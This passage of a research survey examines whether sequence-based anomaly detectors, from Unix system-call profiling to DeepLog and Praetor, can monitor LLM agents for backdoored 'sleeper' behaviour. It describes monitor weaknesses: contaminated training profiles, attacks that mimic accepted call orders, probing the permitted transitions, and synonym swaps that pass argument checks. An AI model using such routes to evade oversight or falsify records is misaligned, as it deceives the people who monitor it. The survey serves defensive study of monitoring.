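Other researchers had proposed that the next system call becomes almost fully predictable from the calls before it at a window length of six. Tan and Maxion tested this on a stream of 100,000 random symbols and found that predictability also seemed to level off at six. In random data of that size, nearly every longer sequence occurs only once, so the symbol that follows it appears fully predictable. The leveling off is therefore weak evidence for the right window length.

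They also ran a controlled experiment on artificial streams of a million events, inserting one minimal foreign sequence of two to nine events into each and trying windows from 2 to 15. Stide detected the sequence whenever the window was at least as long as the sequence, and never otherwise. A detector based on a Markov model detected it at every window length.

The test favored the Markov detector because Tan and Maxion built the inserted sequences from pieces that were rare in training. The support agent's sequence consists of common pieces. `send_email` follows `write_summary` every day, so a Markov chain that looks back one call would not flag that step.

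A defender can't find the right window length by studying harmless traces, because it depends on the attack. If the training data doesn't contain all normal behavior, an overlong window does harm beyond the extra computing time, which Tan and Maxion considered the only drawback.

### Gaps and contamination in the training data

Li and Das (2018), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, worked out what a long window costs when the training data has gaps. Let $\ell_A$ be the length of the shortest new sequence in an attack trace, and $\ell_H$ the length of the shortest new sequence in harmless activity that was missing from the training data. A window of length $w$ detects the attack without any false alarm exactly when

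$$\ell_A \leq w < \ell_H$$

Sometimes no window length separates an attack from harmless behavior. Suppose the only training trace is `read, write, read`. An attack produces `read, write, read, write, read`, and a later harmless run produces `write, read, write, read`. In both runs, the shortest sequence not seen in training is `write, read, write`. A window of three flags both runs, and a window of two flags neither.

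To see how much harmless data a profile needs, Li and Das split recordings of several Unix programs into a training part and a test part. They looked for the smallest training part that left no new sequences of six calls or fewer in the rest:

| Recording | Share needed for training | System calls |
|---|---|---|
| `sendmail`, first site | 15% | 236,000 |
| File-transfer server | 36% | 65,000 |
| `sendmail`, second site (UNM) | 50% | 900,000 |
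| `lpr` (MIT) | 78% | 2.3 million |
| `named` | 92% | 8.5 million |
| `xlock` | 99% | 336,000 |

These are best cases, because the researchers tried many starting points and reported the most compact result. A defender who starts recording on an arbitrary day may need more data. For `xlock`, new sequences kept appearing until almost the whole recording was in the profile, so even a profile built from the full recording probably missed some normal sequences.

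The results also help explain why t-stide, the variant that treats rare sequences as suspicious, did so badly in earlier tests. Li and Das point out that discarding rare sequences makes the profile less complete.

Keeping rare sequences is also risky, because if one harmful session enters the training data, stide stores its sequences along with the harmless ones and will not flag them later. Forrest and colleagues note that a system that learns while in use is vulnerable to this, since an attacker can act during the learning period. T-stide might discard a sequence that occurred in only one harmful session, but it would also discard harmless sequences that are equally rare.

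Attacks on computer networks may not be rare. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, cite traffic records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory showing that, on one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside computers each probed at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about eight million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. A profile trained on this traffic would include probing as normal behavior.

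One way to clean the data is to keep only patterns that recur. Gates and Taylor describe a research group that kept the connections matching patterns common to three different days, assuming that attacks would not last that long. But network probes do last that long, and the support agent's forbidden email would also pass this filter if long conversations triggered it every day.

### Unusual activity that does no harm

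Even if a defender could collect complete and clean training data, an alarm would reliably indicate that something new had happened, but not that anyone had done harm.

Gates and Taylor cite a 1990 study of a computer science department's network in which none of the unusual traffic was malicious. It came from a flood of automatic messages between machines, a faulty device that kept transmitting, a new network protocol and a graduate student's project. A 2005 study sorted unusual network traffic into eight classes, only four of which could be attacks. The others included equipment outages and sudden surges in visitors to a website.

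More training data doesn't solve this problem. An outage is unusual, so a detector that flags it is working correctly. But an administrator looking for intruders still has to investigate and dismiss the alarm. Gates and Taylor doubt that administrators have the time or interest to do this, given how many known threats they already deal with.

What counts as harm also varies between organizations. File-sharing software may be forbidden at a military site but ordinary at a university. One company may want its support agent to forward tickets to an outside repair firm, while another would consider this a leak. A profile records only what has usually happened, so the company has to specify what is allowed.

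Gates and Taylor recommend instead that a defender first decide which malicious activities to detect, then ask which of their characteristics are likely to look unusual, and build a detector for those. For the forbidden email, a defender following this approach would consider the relationship between the recipient and the ticket before the order of the calls.

Their paper is a deliberately provocative discussion rather than an experiment, and it mainly addresses network traffic, which mixes the activity of many programs and people. They concede that unusual activity on a single system might usually be malicious. An agent with one narrow job is closer to that case. But even on single systems, Hofmeyr and colleagues' detector reacted to mail loops and failed print jobs, so some alarms will come from ordinary faults.

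### Harm that changes no recorded event

A word processor could silently change one figure in a financial report whenever the user saves it. The program would still open the file, write to it and close it, with the system calls in their normal order and the usual file name and amount of text. A system-call detector would miss the change because it doesn't record the content of the file.

An LLM agent has many opportunities for this kind of harm because much of its work is writing. The support agent could record a promised refund of \$50 as \$500, and the event would still be `write_summary`. Lu and colleagues' models gave unhelpfully short answers from the ninth turn onward, which required no tool call.

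Checking each call's arguments, such as file names, would not reveal the altered refund, because the file and its name are as expected. A longer window or another month of training data would not help either.

### Predicting the next event with a neural network

Stide can only look up sequences in a list, so researchers hoped neural networks, which learn more flexible patterns, would make better profiles. A well-known early example, *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017), treated a computer's log like text in a simple language and trained a network to predict the next entry.

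The system first separates the fixed part of each log message from the values that vary. "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes the event type "Took * seconds to build instance" and the value 10. The network then receives the last $h$ event types and estimates a probability for every type that could come next:

$$P(e_t = e \mid e_{t-h}, \ldots, e_{t-1})$$

DeepLog learns how likely each possible next event is from normal logs alone. During monitoring, it ranks the possible events from most to least likely and flags the actual event if it is not among the top $k$. It accepts several events because more than one may be normal. For example, after a computer tries to connect to another, the next message may report either a connection or a wait.

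The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the events one at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read. At each step, learned gates control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new event to add. The network can therefore learn that an event matters several steps later, without storing every exact sequence as stide does.

For the support agent with the changed job, the network might assign `send_email` a probability of 95% after `read_manual, write_summary` but only 1% after `read_ticket, write_summary`. In the second case, `read_ticket` and `read_manual` would be more likely to come next. The detector would flag the forbidden email with $k = 2$, but with $k = 3$ it would accept the email as the third most likely event, despite the 1% probability. A detector with few event types needs a small $k$ or a threshold on the probability itself.

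### The results on HDFS

Du and colleagues tested DeepLog on logs from HDFS, a system that stores files across many computers. The logs had 11.2 million entries of 29 types, and a session was all the entries about one block of stored data. DeepLog was trained on only 4,855 normal sessions, then tested on 553,366 normal sessions and 15,200 abnormal ones. It looked at the previous ten entries and accepted the next one if it was among the nine types it ranked most likely, nearly a third of all types.

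They compared it with several simpler methods. Two of these only count how often each event type occurs in a session and ignore order. One uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to detect unusual combinations of counts. The other learns fixed relationships between counts, such as two event types always occurring equally often. A third method is essentially a Markov chain.

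The table gives the results per session. The F-measure combines precision $P$ and the detection rate $D$ into one number, $2PD/(P + D)$, which equals 1 for a perfect detector:

| Method | Information about order | Missed sessions | False alarms | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | None | 5,400 | 277 | 0.79 |
| Relationships between counts | None | 1,217 | 2,122 | 0.91 |
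| Markov chain | One previous event | 739 | 1,360 | 0.94 |
| DeepLog | Ten previous events | 619 | 833 | 0.96 |

DeepLog did best, and it raised more than a third fewer false alarms than the Markov chain, which is a real gain. But a method that ignores order scored 0.91, and taking one previous event into account raised this to 0.94. HDFS is therefore a poor test of whether a detector can learn long patterns.

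The comparison probably favors the simpler methods slightly, since Du and colleagues tried different settings for them and reported the best results. The Markov chain used only the previous event because longer histories made it much worse. DeepLog's performance stayed fairly stable as they varied its settings, a practical advantage that the table doesn't show.

Choosing $k$ still involved a trade-off. With $k = 5$, DeepLog missed only one abnormal session, compared with 619 at $k = 9$, but about 0.2% of normal events fell outside the top five. HDFS sessions average about 20 events, so up to 4% of normal sessions (about 22,000) could have raised false alarms, compared with 833 at $k = 9$.

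### Which limits a neural detector eases

DeepLog still uses a window of only the last ten events. Within that window, it can flag an unlikely event even if each short piece of the sequence is familiar. A network that reads the whole session would have no fixed cutoff, but it would still have to learn from the training data that a distant event matters. It might not learn this if harmless sessions contain few examples of the difference it makes.

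A network can also accept a harmless sequence it has never seen, if it resembles familiar ones. How well this works depends on how much the system changes. Du and colleagues tested DeepLog on logs from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, where many event types appeared only during certain periods. They trained it on the first 1% of the normal entries and ran it on the rest. It detected every abnormal entry but also flagged 40.1% of the normal ones. Training on the first 10% of the log lowered that share only to 38.2%.

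After DeepLog was trained on 1% of the entries, its false alarm rate fell to 1.7% when a simulated user reported each false alarm and the network adjusted to it. The simulated user was always right. By the same figures, about 74,000 normal entries still raised alarms, along with nearly 350,000 abnormal ones. A real administrator could not check that many one by one, although many would probably be repetitions. An administrator who mistook an attack for a false alarm would also teach the network to accept it.

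Neural networks offer no special protection against contaminated training data. DeepLog treats everything in its training log as normal, so if the forbidden email occurs there often enough, the model learns to predict it as a likely next event. A single bad session may have less effect than it would on stide, because the network learns probabilities instead of storing a list of sequences.

DeepLog checks more than the order of events. For each event type, a separate neural network predicts the accompanying values, including the time since the previous entry, and DeepLog flags large prediction errors. The researchers twice slowed a computer network while it was copying data to new virtual machines, and this check detected both delays. In a test on security logs, DeepLog detected five of six suspicious activities. It missed the first appearance of a computer with an undocumented address, which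 closely resembles an email sent to an unfamiliar recipient.

Du and colleagues do not claim that DeepLog detects harm that leaves no trace. They assume that an attack either disturbs the system enough to change its log or triggers an entry from another security monitor. The altered refund does neither. An alarm also still shows only that something is unusual. The only false alarm in the security test came from a message that suddenly repeated many times but was not part of an attack.

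Most of the abnormal sessions in these tests were faults, such as failed writes and timeouts. Some faults are easy to detect because they produce an error message that never occurs in normal operation. A model that misbehaves through its ordinary tools produces no error, so a high score on fault benchmarks is weak evidence that a detector would catch this misbehavior.

### How benchmarks exaggerated the progress

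Many neural detectors followed DeepLog. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024), for example, presents one based on a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. It uses the order, timing and meaning of log messages. Reported F-measures on HDFS were above 0.9 for most of these neural detectors.

Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, re-examined five leading models on four public datasets. They varied how training data was chosen, how log entries were grouped into sequences, the share of abnormal cases and the number of wrong labels. Each of these significantly affected the results, and none of the models worked well in every condition. They concluded that log-based anomaly detection remained an unsolved problem. Another comparison, summarized in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, found that simple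 models can outperform more complex ways of representing log data.

One recurring error is leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the detector during training. Randomly splitting sessions into training and test sets can cause it. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that most HDFS sessions repeat one of a few patterns of event counts, so a random split puts the same patterns in both sets. A detector can then score well by memorizing them.

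The way sessions are split between training and testing can change how many false alarms a detector appears to raise. Suppose a company records the same number of support sessions in each of ten weeks. In week eight, it introduces a new kind of request, which makes up 20% of sessions from then on. A detector that memorizes patterns and trains on a random half of the sessions will have seen the new kind many times and may raise no false alarms. If it trains on the first five weeks instead, it flags every new request in the last three, which is 12% of the test sessions. Only the second test resembles real use. *Try with Simpler* (2023) likewise warns that leakage between training and test data hides the problem of log events the detector has never seen.

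Some detectors give more weight to rare event types, or start from a list of all the types a system can produce. If researchers compute the weights or the list from the entire log, information about the test period leaks into the detector even without labels. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* varies these two kinds of leakage separately. It also compares random splits with chronological splits and with splits that keep each group of sessions entirely in the training set or the test set.

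Benchmarks also contain far too many abnormal cases. In DeepLog's HDFS test, 2.7% of the sessions were abnormal, 95% of DeepLog's alarms were correct, and its false alarm rate was 0.15% per session. If only one session in 10,000 were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, only 6% of DeepLog's alarms would be correct, and about 4% of the Markov chain's.

The third common error is to choose the alarm threshold on the test data. Gates and Taylor describe a detector whose developers used simulated network traffic. On one day of the training data, a threshold of 8.5 detected 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 4%. On the test data, the best threshold was 7.0, which detected 99.9% with a false alarm rate of 14%. Someone using the detector would have to set the threshold before seeing the attacks, so the second result doesn't show how well it would have worked for them.

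A defender who suspects a sleeper model usually has no examples of the payload and has to set the threshold from harmless sessions alone. A benchmark gives a fair estimate of performance in that situation only if its designers set the threshold the same way, using sessions recorded before the test period.

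## Is the behavior of an LLM agent regular enough to profile?

Profiling depends on normal behavior repeating. Programs repeat their behavior a great deal and people much less, so the value of profiling an LLM agent depends on which it resembles.

### A measure of regularity

Lee and Xiang (2001), in *Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection*, proposed measuring regularity with conditional entropy. This is the average uncertainty about the next event for someone who knows the events before it. If $y$ is the recent history and $x$ is the next event, then

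$$H(X \mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 P(x \mid y)$$

The result is in bits. Zero bits means that the history fully determines the next event, and each extra bit is equivalent to doubling the number of equally likely choices.

Suppose that after opening a ticket, the support agent writes a summary 90% of the time and consults the product manual 10% of the time. The uncertainty at that step is

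$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

An agent that is equally likely to choose any of eight tools has an uncertainty of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Conditional entropy is the average of this uncertainty over all histories, weighted by how often each history occurs.

With the 90/10 choice, an email sent straight after opening a ticket stands out. If `send_email` is instead one of eight equally likely tools, it looks like any other call, and a detector that flagged it would raise a false alarm on one in eight harmless calls.

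A profile also needs more training data when entropy is higher. Suppose each agent faces the same choice at every call, and a defender stores every six-call window from 10,000 calls. For the 90/10 agent, about 0.06% of later harmless windows would be new. The eight-tool agent has 262,144 equally likely windows, so about 96% of its later harmless windows would be new.

Lee and Xiang measured the conditional entropy of `sendmail`'s system calls and trained classifiers to predict the next call. Entropy was below 0.7 bits given the two previous calls and very small given five or six. The classifiers' error rate on harmless traces followed the same trend. But even Tan and Maxion's random symbols looked predictable given a long history, so the figures for short histories are more reliable.

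Splitting the data can make it more regular. Lee and Xiang measured the entropy of connection records on four days of simulated network traffic. It was 5.8 to 7.4 bits when they analyzed all computers together, but 3.0 to 3.6 bits when they analyzed each destination computer separately. An agent that does several jobs might similarly need a separate profile for each job.

### Profiling people

A masquerader is someone who uses another person's computer account. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, compared six ways of detecting masqueraders from the names of the Unix commands run on an account. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users, used 50 of these users as targets, and inserted stretches of the other users' commands into the targets' records.

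Each target's first 5,000 commands formed the profile. The researchers divided the rest into blocks of 100, of which about 5% came from masqueraders, and analyzed them without knowing which ones. The rates below are per block:

| Method | What it examines | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Markov chain | Which command follows which | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Multistep Markov model | The ten previous commands, or only frequencies if many commands are unfamiliar | 49.3% | 3.2% |
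| Next-command prediction | Whether each command is among the four most likely | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new for this user or rare among all users | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Sequence matching | Similarity to ten-command sequences in the profile | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| Compression | How well new commands compress together with old ones | 34.2% | 5.0% |

The researchers aimed for a 1% false alarm rate with four of these methods, but none achieved it. When they adjusted the thresholds afterward to produce that rate, the best methods detected only about 30% of the masqueraders' blocks. The uniqueness method did best at false alarm rates between 1% and 5%, even though it ignores order.

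In 2002 a naive Bayes classifier, which also ignores order and compares how often each command occurs, detected about 61% of the masqueraders' blocks, 56% more than the uniqueness method. Its false alarm rate was 1.3% per 100 commands, which is still high for such a rare attack.

The order of commands did help in some cases. One masquerader repeatedly ran `sed`, `ln` and `sh`, all of which the account's owner had used before, but never in that order. The methods that examined transitions gave these blocks high scores, while the uniqueness and compression methods gave them low ones.

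People are harder to profile than programs, largely because no code fixes the order of their commands, and that order changes with the task. Users also differ greatly from each other. Nearly half of the distinct commands in the training data were each used by only one person. False alarms often came in long runs, as one would expect when someone starts a new project.

The experiment was also unusually difficult because the "masqueraders" were ordinary users doing their own work, so they gave no sign of malicious intent. A real intruder might spend more time looking for valuable files. Ben Salem and Stolfo's *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach* therefore profiled how users search their computers, which may reveal their intent, and treated departures from that profile as signs of a masquerader.

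In another respect, the task in the experiment was easier than detecting a sleeper model. A masquerader supplied at least 100 consecutive commands, while the support agent's payload is a single email in the middle of its normal work.

### Where agents fall

Two groups have measured the entropy of agents' actions. Jia and Li (2025), in *AutoTool*, recorded 6,014 tool calls by an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, analyzed twelve public datasets, including traces of SWE-agent, which fixes problems in software projects. The entropies, in bits, were:

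| | No history | One previous event | Two previous events | Three previous events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld agent | 3.50 | 2.52 | 1.93 | – |
| SWE-agent | 2.16 | 1.06 | – | 0.79 |

Both agents are much more predictable than random tool choice, but apparently less predictable than `sendmail`, whose entropy was below 0.7 bits given the two previous calls. An entropy of 1.93 bits is equivalent to an even choice among nearly four tools, so a payload could easily look normal.

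The SWE-agent figures probably overstate its regularity. Cho and colleagues' event labels keep little more than the name of a tool or command, and their traces include tool responses, which usually follow a tool call automatically. Including these responses lowers the average entropy without making the agent's own choices more predictable.

An average can also hide large differences between steps. In ScienceWorld, the agent followed `go_to` with `look_around` 88.7% of the time, while other steps were much less predictable. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports a small test in which researchers repeatedly restarted a coding agent from each of ten points. Its next action varied at five of them and was the same every time at the other five. A detector could therefore allow little variation at the predictable steps and more elsewhere, but it would then be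 more likely to miss misbehavior at the less predictable steps.

### Clear tasks and vague ones

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, analyzed 656 runs of Anthropic's Claude models using only the number, order and variety of the agent's tool calls. It reports that these features were enough to detect misbehavior with 100% precision on well-defined tasks, but were much less reliable on vague ones. About 30% of the misbehaving runs looked completely normal until the company compared their outputs with those of other runs.

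Perfect precision doesn't show how many misbehaving runs the detector missed. Precision also depends on the base rate of misbehavior, which was probably much higher in this study than in ordinary use because Datadog used adversarial prompts to provoke it. Datadog also has a commercial interest in the result, so independent evidence matters.

Some of that evidence comes from Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, who ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. For each pair of runs, Yagubyan computed the similarity of the tool order as

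$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer trace}}$$

where the edit distance is the number of calls someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one trace into the other. Two three-call traces that differ in one call have a similarity of 0.67. A second measure gives the share of arguments that two runs have in common:

| | Similarity of tool order | Agreement of arguments |
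|---|---|---|
| Clear tasks | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous tasks | 0.79 | 0.52 |

One ambiguous task was "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The results point in the same direction as Datadog's, but the gap in tool order is modest, and only four of the tasks were ambiguous. Yagubyan measured consistency, not detection. Agents in real use probably vary more, because most of the tasks needed only a few calls and the simulated tools always returned the same results.

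The low agreement between arguments makes it harder for a defender to catch a disguised payload by recording them. Much of this variation was harmless, such as different wording in a search. One remedy is to record broad categories instead. When Lee and Xiang added file names to their `sendmail` data, they replaced each name with "system", "user" or "other", because full names would have made the data very irregular. The categories slightly lowered both the entropy and the error rate. Recording only whether an email goes to the ticket's customer, as suggested earlier, works the same way.

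Unusual traces may also come from ordinary mistakes. Yagubyan found that agents completed 90% of tasks correctly where their tool order was most consistent and 61% where it was least consistent. A detector of departures from the usual order would therefore flag many failed runs that involve no misbehavior.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 factual questions, ten times each. The agent had only three tools, but ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. Mehta then gave the same models 50 coding tasks with unrestricted use of shell commands. The standard deviation of the number of steps was 8% to 22% of the mean on the questions and 18% to 69% on the coding tasks. The coding runs used a lower temperature (less random sampling), which would normally make them more alike, so the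 greater variation probably comes from the tasks.

Turning off random sampling made some agents much more consistent. In a smaller test with sampling off, two of the four models took the same route every time they repeated a question, but one still averaged 2.3 different routes over five runs. Turning off sampling reduces variation only between repeats of the same task. A profile also has to cover differences between tasks, which may be larger.

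Agents with no fixed task behave least regularly. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), 13 runs of the coding agent Claude Code started from identical conditions in a virtual world and lasted 30 hours each. The runs differed markedly in which activities the agent took up and when. A profile built from 12 of them might therefore help little in judging the 13th.

The case for profiling agents is therefore strongest for narrow jobs. In *AGENT-SENTRY*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent built for a specific purpose, such as banking, tends to repeat the same flows of tool calls even though it could combine its tools in any order. They exclude general-purpose assistants from their design. The support agent, with three tools and one routine, fits their description of a purpose-built agent well. A research or coding assistant is more like the Unix users, although its tool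 order is probably more regular than theirs.

### When normal behavior changes overnight

A profile can become outdated even if the agent behaves regularly. Suppose the company gives the support agent a new tool, `check_order`, and tells it to use the tool before writing each summary. The three-call routine now has four calls, and any six consecutive calls include `check_order` at least once, so stide would find no full window in its profile. After the change, nearly every session would raise an alarm.

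A changed prompt can have subtler effects. If the company tells the agent to consult the manual more often, the 90/10 choice might become 50/50. Stide would not flag this, because it ignores frequencies and both calls are in its training data. If a detector uses probabilities, its probabilities would now be wrong.

Lee and Xiang proposed a way to measure this kind of mismatch, which they call relative conditional entropy. If $P$ describes the new data and $Q$ the profile, it is

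$$\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x \mid y)}{Q(x \mid y)}$$

This is zero when the two match. For the change from 90/10 to 50/50, it is about 0.74 bits at that step. Between the training and test data for `sendmail`, it stayed below 0.05 bits, and the classifiers made more errors on harmless data where it was higher. The company could compute it each day and distrust the profile after a jump. (It would have to give events missing from the profile a small probability, since a probability of zero makes the result infinite.)

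Relative entropy is much less useful for finding rare misbehavior. Suppose the profile gives `send_email` a probability of 0.01% immediately after `read_ticket`, and a backdoor raises this to 0.1%. The relative entropy at that step is only about 0.002 bits, which would be too small to distinguish from everyday changes.

Replacing the model might matter less than replacing the tools. Cho and colleagues studied four models' traces on simulated customer service tasks and concluded that the software, tools and tasks around a model shape the order of its actions more than the model does. Automata built separately for each model shared a common core of 80% to 92% of their transitions, though the remaining 8% to 20% could still cause many false alarms after a switch from one model to another. A single automaton built from all four models' traces could reproduce each model's traces perfectly, but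 this is weaker evidence because such an automaton should be able to do so almost by construction.

The surrounding setup can also affect an agent's behavior. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) sorts 126 configurations of coding agents into five types by features such as how often an agent repeats an earlier pattern, and four of the types are largely separate. All this evidence about drift is indirect because it compares different agents rather than following one agent through an update.

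### Relearning without absorbing the misbehavior

Updating the profile with recent sessions is the obvious response to drift, but the detector may then learn the misbehavior too. Suppose it catches the forbidden email 90% of the time and adds every session without an alarm to its profile. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten triggered sessions is 65%, and one missed session is enough to contaminate stide's profile.

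Schonlau and colleagues tried several safeguards. For the uniqueness method, they added a block to the profile only if its score was well below the alarm threshold. For the Bayesian Markov chain, they waited for three consecutive blocks without an alarm and added only the middle one, since a masquerader might be about to start or have just left. They also gave commands less weight as they aged, so habits the user had dropped would fade from the profile.

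Updating the profile improved the uniqueness method and the multistep Markov model but made compression and sequence matching worse. Compression got worse because its updates left out high-scoring blocks as a safeguard. This lowered the average score in the profile, and with it the alarm threshold, until the user's normal variation looked like an attack. A cautious update rule can therefore raise the false alarm rate, while a permissive one lets misbehavior into the profile.

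These safeguards also depend on change being gradual. After a model update, most sessions may raise alarms, leaving almost no data for a rule that learns only from alarm-free sessions. The company would then have to start a new profile, which could again be contaminated.

A person can review the new sequences before they enter the profile, but only if there are few of them. Once the support agent's new four-call routine is under way, it produces four distinct six-call windows, which someone could check in minutes. If the agent that chooses evenly among eight tools gained a ninth, it could produce 269,297 new windows.

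## How well have sequence detectors worked on LLM agents?

Researchers have adapted the Unix method to LLM agents, mostly agents with narrow tasks. The most direct adaptation, Dang's monitor Praetor, learns from harmless traces alone and blocks any tool call that departs from them. It blocked nearly all attacks on agents with a fixed routine but was less effective on agents with open-ended tasks.

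### How Praetor builds its profile

Praetor turns harmless traces into a finite automaton. Each state consists of a tool and the $w$ tools that the agent called just before it:

$$s_j = \big(t_j,\ (t_{j-w}, \ldots, t_{j-1})\big)$$

Dang calls $w$ the context width and sets it to 3 by default. When one state follows another in a harmless trace, Praetor adds a transition between them. During use, it blocks a tool call if the current state has no transition for that tool.

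A state covers $w + 1$ calls, so a state and the next call together cover $w + 2$. At the default width, Praetor therefore checks the order of calls much as stide does with a window of five. It also deletes states with fewer than three recorded outgoing transitions, which is similar to how t-stide treats rare sequences.

For the support agent, the state for `read_ticket` has no transition to `send_email`, so Praetor blocks an email at that point. Order alone can't reveal an email to the outsider after a summary, so Praetor also attaches limits to each transition, based on the arguments it saw there in training:

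- A number must lie within the range seen in training, widened by 5% at each end.
- A value from a fixed set of categories must match one seen in training.
- A text must be close in meaning to the texts seen in training.
- A sensitive argument, such as a file path, must exactly match a value seen in training. A person has to specify which argument names count as sensitive.

To compare meanings, a small language model converts each text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. If $e_1, \ldots, e_m$ are the embeddings of the training texts and $\bar{e}$ is their normalized average, Praetor accepts a new text whose distance from $\bar{e}$ is at most

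$$r = \max_j D(e_j, \bar{e}) + 0.05$$

where $D$ is cosine distance, which measures the angle between two embeddings.

### Attacks on five kinds of agent

Dang used attacks from Agent Security Bench, a public test suite. They included malicious instructions in the agent's data, tampered tools and manipulated memory. There were five kinds of attack, with 1,000 attempts of each kind against each agent. An attempt counted as a success if the agent carried out the malicious action:

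| Agent's job | Number of tools | Attack success with Praetor |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 15 | 1.5% |
| Operating-system automation | 45 | 3.2% |
| Database administration | – | 1.9% |
| Travel planning | 32 | 8.6% |
| Research | 64 | 12.6% |

The first three jobs are structured workflows. Attacks on these agents succeeded 2.2% of the time on average, compared with 79.0% without protection and 12.8% with Aegis, a monitor that judges each call separately. The travel planner had fewer tools than the operating-system agent but a much higher attack success rate, so the regularity of the work probably matters more than the number of tools.

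Some attacks could have been stopped without checking the order of tool calls. For the customer-service agent, 42% of the multi-step attempts to steal data ended with a tool that the agent never used in training, so a list of permitted tools would have blocked them. For the operating-system agent, the share was 15%.

The test may have made the remaining attacks too easy to recognize, because the harmless traces came from a different collection, ToolBench. Praetor blocks whatever is unfamiliar, so it could block an attack based on differences between the two collections that are unrelated to harm. A fairer test would compare harmless and attacked runs of the same agent on the same tasks.

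### The cost of a wider context

Dang also wrote 200 attacks that begin with three harmless calls and then make a malicious one. These "context-sequential" attacks exploit monitors that take too little of the earlier trace into account. The table shows how the width affected them, the five ordinary kinds of attack and the agent's harmless work:

| Context width | Context-sequential attacks that succeeded | Ordinary attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks that failed |
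|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 15% | – |
| 2 | 45% | 8.5% | – |
| 3 | 0% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | – | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | – | 2.0% | 7.1% |

With a narrow context, Praetor can't connect the malicious call with how the session began. Widening the context splits the training data among so many states that Praetor deletes some legitimate ones for having too few examples. Stide's window has the same trade-off.

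The evidence on attacks is stronger than the evidence on harmless work. None of the 200 attack attempts succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.8%. Two of 100 harmless runs failed (2.0%), which is consistent with a true failure rate of 0.2% to 7.0%. The 3.2% and 7.1% rates can't be shares of 100 runs, and Dang doesn't give their run counts. If each came from about 100 runs, the true rates could be roughly 0.6% to 8.5% and 3% to 14%. The upward trend is plausible, since a detector with a wider context generally accepts fewer sequences, but its size is very uncertain.

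Counting failed tasks also underestimates false alarms. Praetor blocked 12 calls in the 100 harmless runs, but only two of the runs failed, presumably because the agent could usually recover. So between 2% and 12% of the runs had false alarms. Even at 2%, if one session in 10,000 misbehaved, at most 0.5% of the sessions with alarms would involve misbehavior.

Training on 5,000 traces instead of 500 reduced the share of harmless tasks that failed to 0.2%, while attack success remained low at 2.6%. Drift increased failures, with 24% of harmless tasks failing after Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools. Adding 350 sequences that a person had approved reduced this to 3.8% and took an estimated 8.75 hours of work.

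### Why the argument limits mattered most

In another test, Dang created 1,000 attack traces by adding data-stealing actions to harmless openings. Only 14 matched an order that Praetor accepted, and its limits on text arguments blocked all 14. With so few cases, the true share of such traces that would get past those limits could be as high as 23%.

By this count, checking the order of calls accounted for most of the filtering. Dang nonetheless concludes that the argument limits provide most of the final protection, because an attacker can discover the accepted order. A simulated attacker that could try 100 calls from each state and observe which ones Praetor blocked found 88% of the permitted transitions, including those to all the high-value tools. But only 1.2% of its attacks succeeded, because the argument limits rejected about 98% of the malicious values it tried. When Dang switched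 off the text limits, the success rate of attacks through tampered tools rose from 3.0% to 18.5%.

A triggered model already follows the order, so it doesn't need to discover it. If the model changes only the email's recipient, only Praetor's argument limits could stop it.

Those limits also have a serious weakness. When Dang replaced words in malicious arguments with synonyms, 18% of 500 variants passed the text check. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments reduced this to 0.4%, but that result depends on someone having listed every sensitive argument.

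All of the context-sequential attacks succeeded at a width of 1, which is also hard to reconcile with Dang's conclusion. Either the argument limits were switched off in that test or they stopped none of these attacks.

### Four detectors that use more than order

*TraceAegis* checks both the order of an agent's steps and the context in which they occur. It sorts tools into levels by the order in which the agent normally uses them, then splits each trace into small units so that two independent steps can occur in either order without raising an alarm. An LLM summarizes the conditions under which each unit occurs in harmless traces, such as a report of knee pain before a referral to orthopedics, and checks new traces against them.

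In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network to compare an agent's planned steps with its task. The network compresses the plan into 128 numbers and learns to reconstruct the steps from them. It also learns to give a task and its correct plan similar representations. A plan can therefore count as anomalous because its steps don't fit together or don't suit the task.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter LLM to read an agent's entire run, including its written reasoning, and identify the first wrong step.

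Sequeira and colleagues' Agent-Sentry examines the order in which an agent calls tools and whether each argument came from the user's request or a tool's output. It learns from attacks as well as harmless runs, then allows patterns that occurred only in harmless runs and blocks those that occurred only in attacks. For all other patterns, an LLM decides whether the action fits the user's request.

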